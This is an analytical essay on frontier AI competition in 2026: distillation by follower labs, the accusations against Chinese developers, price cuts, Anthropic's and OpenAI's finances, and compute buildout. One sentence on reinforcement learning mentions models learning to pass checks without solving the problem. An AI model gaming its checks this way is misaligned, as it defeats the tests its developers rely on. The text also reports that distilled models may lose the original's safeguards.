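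Leaders can also learn from followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights, and researchers move between them in both directions. Epoch AI cites a study of other industries in which a 10% rise in R&D by firms working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is not the same as compute, but Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

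### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. In distillation, a developer collects a set of tasks, has a stronger model answer them, removes the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

DeepSeek used R1 and about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compared the models' scores on AIME and MATH, which consist of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

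| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the smallest model scored only a little higher. A follower that published only the MATH results would seem to have copied much more of R1 than it had.

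The savings in compute also varied by test. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score by several times, and for a given MATH score by a hundred times or more. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across wider sets of tasks, distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times, but probably not by ten times. It bases this on rough evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

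The 4.5-fold saving in the example is consistent with that guess, but so are most of the other savings in the table of rates, so the match isn't strong confirmation. It does mean that distillation could explain a four-month lag even if the follower had made no major discovery of its own.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models, in breach of its terms of service. It listed over 16 million exchanges, many about coding and using software tools. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives the rough totals below.

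| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

Anthropic named DeepSeek first, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expected these to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The other two companies' totals were large enough to matter. For comparison, the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3, which trains the model to imitate good answers, came to about 20 billion tokens. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also warned that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

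The White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation on 22 July, saying that Moonshot AI had stolen American technology to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Claude Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July.

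Xian's dates may understate the interval, because Fable 5 was already on an outside index by 17 June. Even four weeks would leave little time to use Fable 5's outputs in a new model. Lambert also thinks, in *How distillation is used today*, that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. But the timing does not rule out the use of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic alleged in February.

China's commerce ministry, which rejected the accusation, also pointed to the short interval. It said that American companies had distilled Chinese models and that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

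American companies build on Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several recent launches of this kind. However, Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to use, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

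The dispute grew in September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of industrial-scale distillation (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The ministry called this groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). OpenAI then accused Moonshot AI as well on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

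### How much distillation explains

Some researchers who train models think that Chinese developers' own work matters more than what their models learn from a stronger model's answers. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that those answers mainly help at the start, by teaching a model enough to solve some problems, and that the largest gains then come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without example answers, which worked but was less efficient and slightly odd.

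Beren sees distillation as a cheaper substitute for human experts. American developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for experts' worked solutions, and Chinese developers could hire experts in China. Beren's view is informed but not neutral, because Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils.

Lambert makes a similar argument from experience with open models. Distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and needs a first set of good answers. Its overall effect is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model isn't always the best one to distill from, and training on the wrong model's answers can make a developer's own model worse.

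*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents the opposing case. A model that starts with good examples can solve more of the problems it is given during reinforcement learning, so it learns more from that stage. Developers can also use a stronger model to grade difficult answers. CNAS adds that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to distil on this scale if it brought them no benefit.

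That shows distillation is worth its price, but it is cheap compared with training a frontier model. At Claude Fable 5's July rate of $50 per million output tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost about $20 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run in the hundreds of millions. Distillation could therefore be worthwhile even if it improved a model only slightly.

Nobody outside these companies can directly measure the effect of distillation. CNAS notes that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Comparing models' strengths and weaknesses is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in science and software, which may be easy to distil, but their developers may also have chosen to concentrate on them.

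On this evidence, distillation probably saves followers time and money but isn't essential. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent labs. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

### What DeepSeek's published cost excluded

DeepSeek's figures made catching up look very cheap. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

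Many people compared it with American companies' much larger budgets anyway. The journalist Lovely described the resulting story as a small company matching billion-dollar models "for mere millions". Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. R1 was also about 27 times cheaper than o1 for customers, but that price is separate from the cost of training.

A company that repeated DeepSeek's final training run from its published instructions might pay about $5.6 million, but DeepSeek also had to pay for the ideas that failed. The costs left out of that figure are large, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

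Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek's savings were about what past progress would predict, and researchers at leading American companies told Lovely the same. They had an interest in playing down a competitor, and the numbers only partly support them. Amodei has guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, the eight months between GPT-4o and R1 would bring a 2.5-fold saving, but Epoch AI's figures imply a tenfold one. Either OpenAI used much less compute for o1 than Epoch AI guessed, or DeepSeek did better than the trend.

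### Where followers may stall

Followers that copy still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so followers may not be able to check a promising method properly on small models.

Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that the compute gap could widen, partly because of American export controls on chips. In the illustrative example, if the compute gap grew from tenfold to thirtyfold, a follower that made no further savings would take about five months longer to catch up. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

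Reinforcement learning is also hard to copy from outputs. The model must make a very large number of its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute in this stage. Another model's answers are a poor substitute because they don't show which of the model's own habits succeed or fail. The developer also needs a wide range of practice tasks and reliable ways to check the results. Otherwise, the model may learn to pass the checks without solving the problem. Beren considers these problems harder than getting a model to its first correct answers.

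Leaders may also pull ahead by using their own models for research, which Hassabis said they were starting to do. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Followers can do the same, and MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. But a leader has stronger models and enough compute to run more of them. If that makes its methods improve faster than everyone else's, followers will fall further behind even if the compute gap stays the same.

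## Prices, profits and customer switching

Followers that are only months behind should limit what the leaders can charge. They seem to have done so for older capabilities and cheaper models, whose prices have fallen sharply. But the best model on sale has not become steadily cheaper, and Anthropic earns several times what it spends running its models for customers.

### The price of a capability and the price of the best model

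The price of a fixed capability is the least a customer must pay for a model that reaches a certain score on a test. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this price was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Competition explains only part of the fall, because models also become cheaper to run. But *The Price of Progress* estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year, which is too slow to explain even the ninefold rate alone. A new rival can also lower the price in one step, as DeepSeek did when R1 undercut o1.

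The best model, by contrast, cost nearly as much per token in 2026 as in 2023, although it was far better. Customers pay separately for input tokens, which they send, and output tokens, which the model writes. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and the same for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 cost $10 when it took the lead in August 2025, but in July 2026 Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, which had topped the Artificial Analysis index in June.

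Prices per token don't quite measure what a task costs, because some models use more tokens than others. Altman's claim in July could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol needs 54% fewer tokens for coding tasks. If so, the same task would cost less than half as much at an unchanged price per token. A model that reasons at length before answering can make a task cost more.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

Within six weeks of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the three leading American developers had each cut a price, launched a cheaper model or dropped a planned increase. The prices in the table come from 虎嗅网's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026) and are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

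| Model | Earlier or planned price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | $1.50 / $7.50 for its predecessor | $0.75 / $3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $3 / $15 planned from September | Stays at $2 / $10 |

OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%. Luna, its lightest model, had the deepest cut, and Google's half-price offer was for a light model too. Cheap open-weight models are probably the closest substitutes for these light models. Some of the reductions were temporary. OpenAI announced Sol's new price for a three-month period, and Google's offer runs until 1 January 2027.

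OpenAI said it had made its models cheaper to run, and Anthropic said it wanted to give businesses building on Sonnet 5 predictable costs. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes the changes to Chinese competition, and AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) gives a similar account. These explanations are compatible, because a company that lowers its running costs can keep the saving as profit, but has more reason to pass it on when customers can switch to a competitor. That competitor may be another American developer, so we can't attribute all of the cuts to Kimi K3.

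Chinese developers were already in a price war with each other. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that analysts expected further cuts as models became more alike and cheaper to run. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Chinese developers cut some prices by as much as 99% in the six months to November.

However, Zhou also found that at least one Chinese developer was charging frontier prices. Moonshot AI set Kimi K3's output price at more than 3.5 times its predecessor's, and DeepSeek warned customers to expect a large price increase. A follower can apparently raise its prices as it nears the frontier, so it threatens the leaders' prices less than you would expect from its low costs.

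Anthropic's accounts show roughly how much price pressure cost the company. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. With the same usage and no price reductions, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher.

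OpenAI may have gained from cutting prices. Its revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, and Bloomberg's sources attributed the rise to new models, a push into AI agents and "aggressive price cuts" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

### Revenue and profit in 2026

Anthropic's results come from its filing with American regulators before its first public share sale. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from press reports about documents for investors. "Adjusted" results leave out pay in shares, and Anthropic's also leave out some charitable costs.

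| | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.2 billion profit | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| Result as a share of revenue | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The profit was $974 million before any adjustment, after a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter.

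Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under long contracts, and to $2 billion in charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, it would have earned about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore poor evidence of a price war, though the expensive compute suggests that developers are competing for chips.

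OpenAI's loss was much larger, and the adjusted figure understates it by leaving out share-based pay. That pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's lead in revenue looks bigger than it is because Anthropic counts everything customers spend on Claude through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Net losses can also mislead. Sacra reports that $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the company records a loss when its own value rises.

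### How a good margin and a loss can coexist

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore 85%, which matches the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

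OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was about 43%, based on its audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) lists $6.05 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft as part of its cost of revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, this payment was about 81% of the total cost of revenue, so that total was about $7.5 billion, compared with revenue of $13.07 billion.

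The table shows how each company spent its money for every dollar of revenue.

| Cost per dollar of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 15 cents | 57 cents |
| Research and development | 60 cents (compute only) | 147 cents |
| Everything else | 30 cents | 56 cents |
| Total, with rounding | 104 cents | 260 cents |

OpenAI and Anthropic both earned more from customers than they spent on serving them, and both lost money after paying for research. The difference between their gross margins is hard to interpret because the periods differ, OpenAI has many more consumers to serve, and the companies may classify costs differently. For example, if Anthropic records its cloud partners' share of sales outside the cost of serving customers, its gross margin will look higher.

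A model can make money over its lifetime while its developer reports a loss. Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model, which then earns $800 million a month above its running costs for six months. The model earns $4.8 billion in total, $1.8 billion more than it cost to develop. But if the company spends $9 billion on a successor during those six months, it reports a loss of $4.2 billion for the period. If the successor cost $3 billion instead, the company would report a profit of $1.8 billion.

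Losses like these partly reflect how fast research budgets are growing. But competition can cause them even without forcing prices down, because a company that stopped building new models would soon be selling an outdated one. Anthropic therefore can't simply keep the money from the 85% margin. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 47% but spending on compute rose by about 77%, judging by the ratios that Sacra reports.

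### How easily customers can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers are free to leave. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts allow them to cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to change this by charging less per token to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute.

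Many customers seem to prefer being able to switch between models. Business leaders told Axios, in *AI's endless game of thrones*, that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so they could switch suppliers. Executives at several Wall Street banks wanted to offer staff a choice of models. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded its customers' access to OpenAI's models.

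Some people switch quickly. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, moved many everyday tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch, according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). But Mozilla promotes open-source software, and one person can change tools more easily than a company can rebuild its systems.

OpenAI's share of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fell from about 55% in the first quarter to 37% in the second. The first-quarter share is based on revenue of $4.7 billion for Anthropic and about $5.7 billion for OpenAI, the amount implied by OpenAI's 18% growth in the second quarter. The shift was very fast for such a large market, and the companies' different accounting methods are unlikely to explain it. However, OpenAI's own revenue was still growing, so most of the shift probably came from new spending on Claude, not from customers leaving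 OpenAI.

OpenAI's share stayed at 37% in the third quarter, even though Anthropic had a difficult few months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames Anthropic's slower growth on several Claude models that users disliked and an impressive new model from OpenAI, and adds that demand may also dip in the summer. If customers switched as soon as another model was better, Anthropic should have lost market share.

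Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much in total, even after subtracting any who left. Departures must therefore have been small compared with the growth. The figure does not show how much these customers spend with rivals, or whether they would stay if the market stopped booming.

Estimates of market share need some care. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. The research firm Emarketer put Anthropic well behind among consumers, expecting 36.6% of American internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. These forecasts are of use rather than spending, and one person can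 use all three.

The two leading companies may be moving into each other's markets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in February to people who use ChatGPT without paying, and that by August these were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

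### Are the models interchangeable?

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition will eventually push the price of using a model close to the cost of producing its tokens. They rely on the Bertrand paradox, a result from economics. Suppose two companies sell identical tokens that cost $2 per million to produce, and both charge $10. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it takes every customer, so the other has to go lower. The price cuts continue until the price reaches $2, even though there are only two sellers.

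The result depends on several conditions, and Narayanan and Kapur think AI meets them unusually well. They consider the leading models very similar, which customers can see from benchmarks. The developers have similar costs, can serve customers anywhere and can change prices at any time. An agreement to keep prices high would be hard to sustain, because cheaper models are only slightly behind the leading ones. Routing software also lets a business send the same request to a different developer's model with little extra work.

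The alternative is a differentiated oligopoly, a market with a few sellers whose products customers do not regard as perfect substitutes. Each seller can charge more than its running costs without losing all its customers. (Whether only one seller might survive is a separate dispute about natural monopoly.) Anthropic's gross margin fits this description much better. Its revenue was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers, a gross margin of about 85%. Enterprise software, Narayanan and Kapur's example of a highly profitable business, has gross margins of 75% or more. Anthropic's margin may be due in part to the lasting differences that Raman and colleagues found between developers' models, such as strength in coding.

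The market for cheaper models is closer to the Bertrand case, in which competition pushes prices down to cost. Huxiu (虎嗅网) puts Chinese developers' gross margin on sales to software builders at 20% to 40%, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% weeks after Kimi K3 came out. Customers have many adequate models to choose from for simple work but only a few for the hardest work.

High margins can also result from a shortage of compute. If developers cannot serve everyone, they can charge high prices even for identical products. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals are consistent with such a shortage. Narayanan and Kapur expect it to be temporary and are predicting what will happen after AI progress slows, so today's margins do not refute their argument. A better test would be whether margins stay high once new data centres have relieved the shortage.

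Narayanan and Kapur think that developers can avoid low margins by selling products that are harder to replace than a model. One example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. It works more like a colleague than a tool. An assistant that takes part in every team's work gradually learns how the company operates, and the company would lose that knowledge if it switched and couldn't transfer it. Because customers can switch easily today, developers may have a stronger reason to make switching difficult later.

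Investors are betting that something will protect Anthropic's profits. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the company's November IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that would be hard to justify if investors expected Anthropic to sell tokens at cost.

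## Spending on computing power and researchers

Anthropic spends most of its high gross margin on developing its next models. According to Epoch AI, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Pay for a few researchers has also reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

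Bidding on this scale fits Hassabis's claim about competition, but a developer would also buy more compute if its customers wanted to use its models more, or if investors offered it cheap funding.

### Who uses the chips

Developers use several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them all into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The estimates below, for December 2025, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover research, training and serving.

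| Developer | H100 equivalents (best estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its electrical capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power rose faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how many chips go to frontier models and how many to cloud customers or to ranking posts and advertisements. Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

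The largest of the five had less than three times as much compute as the smallest, so none had a tenfold advantage over another, as Anthropic has over its smaller Chinese competitors. More compute also did not guarantee a better model. Anthropic was probably third in compute, but eleven months later it had the sole lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

These estimates are a year old, and the market has grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

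### Experiments, training runs and customers

A developer divides its compute between experiments, the final training runs that produce its released models, and serving customers. Published figures usually combine the first two as research and development. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
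|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% ($4.1 billion) | 40% ($2.7 billion) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 73% ($6.5 billion) | 27% ($2.4 billion) |

The table shows how OpenAI divides its computing capacity and how Anthropic divides its costs. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's reading of press reports. For 2026, the table subtracts the cost of serving customers from the $8.945 billion total compute expense reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than that total, so Kahn's figure probably covers all research and development, including pay.

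Customers' payments support the research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), a podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year for each megawatt of capacity. He says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. At those rates, the revenue from one megawatt that serves customers can pay for three or four more that train new models.

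### The cloud companies' building programme

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this compute. Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Cloud companies buy most of the chips and build most of the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) tracked how much Meta and the three largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026.

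| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In October, Microsoft planned to spend $5 billion less than it had planned in July because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a company wants less computing power.

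Much of this money has little to do with the race between frontier developers. Amazon spent about $28 billion of its $79 billion in the third quarter on businesses other than its cloud division. The five developers in the chip estimates probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and recommendation systems.

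The building programme has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and investments, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter, though Google's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and a stock of chips for resale.

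### Reserving capacity before rivals do

New capacity takes years to build, so developers must order it before they know how many customers they will have. In December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little and may not be able to pay if it orders too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

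Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in commitments in its filing of 10 November. It must pay $70.7 billion of that in the year from 30 September, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion. Google has larger obligations, including $924 billion in future purchase commitments.

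Contracts like these can shut rivals out because the supply of new compute is almost fixed in any one year. Once a developer reserves a data centre, latecomers must bid for what is left. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic has been a latecomer too, and took expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter. Power equipment can be bought up in the same way. Patel says some people have bought turbines just to resell them, because a data centre can't open without one.

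A developer's suppliers may also be its rivals. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three have also invested in Anthropic and use its models. To depend on them less, Anthropic has agreed to lease dedicated data centres from other partners for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

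It is harder to find a case where a contract kept a rival from getting computing power. In the best-known deal, xAI rented its competitor Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic's later deals with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A company trying to keep chips from a rival would be unlikely to do this. SpaceX probably expected to earn more from Anthropic's rent than from using the chips itself. The bigger danger for small developers is that companies that earn more from each chip will outbid them.

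Contracts that developers cannot cancel may also lead to lower prices later. Once Anthropic has to pay for a chip even if the chip goes unused, answering another question costs the company very little extra. If demand were lower than expected, Anthropic would do better to cut prices than to leave the chip idle, and competitors with similar contracts would have the same incentive.

### Could two developers control most compute?

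Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Patel puts their share of new compute at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. He argues that they can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each megawatt.

For the forecast to hold, the two developers need a clear majority of the computing power added in 2028, not just the half that Patel expects them to reach by the end of 2027. Patel expects the world to add roughly 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If the two developers take 30% of the new capacity in 2026, 45% in 2027 and 50% in 2028, they will have 66.5 of the 150 new gigawatts, or 44%. If they take 75% in 2028 instead, they will have 84 gigawatts, or 56%. Including older data centres, where their share is smaller,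 would lower both results a little. Newer chips do more with each watt, so counting computing power instead of electricity would give more weight to 2028, but that can't raise the first result above half.

Patel doubts that they could buy that much at close to today's prices. They might have to pay $25 million to $50 million a year for each megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell. If safety concerns or regulation delayed the release of their best models, they would also earn less and so could bid less. Patel mentioned a belief that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, but it lost more than $10 billion, so its bids still depend on investors.

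Epoch AI illustrates a slower rise, in which the two developers start with 20% of the world's compute in May 2026 and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. They would reach 40% after two and a half years and pass half in mid-2029, so a majority by the end of 2028 is possible but looks optimistic.

The answer also depends on what counts as controlling a chip. Patel includes the chips Amazon uses to serve Claude to its own cloud customers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a developer may not be able to switch such chips to research.

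### The debt behind the buildout

The cloud companies have little free cash left, so they are borrowing. The Bank of England examined the risks in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank said the boom was supporting economic growth but leaving the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

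The Bank also estimated the companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). This is much more than they have borrowed because it adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit to existing debt. A guarantee costs nothing unless the other party fails to pay.

Reuters quoted the Bank as calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's financing is circular because three of its compute suppliers may also fund it, with $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If Anthropic's sales stalled, all three could lose a customer and a borrower, and Google's and Amazon's shares in it could also lose value. Williams notes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, and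 that slower growth in the third quarter may be a sign that demand is nearing saturation.

### What Meta offered researchers

Developers spend some of the money on researchers. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to rebuild the company's AI research by recruiting from competitors. Epoch AI reports that he hand-delivered soup to leading researchers, offered them enormous pay packages and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a developer with plenty of compute also finds it easier to hire.

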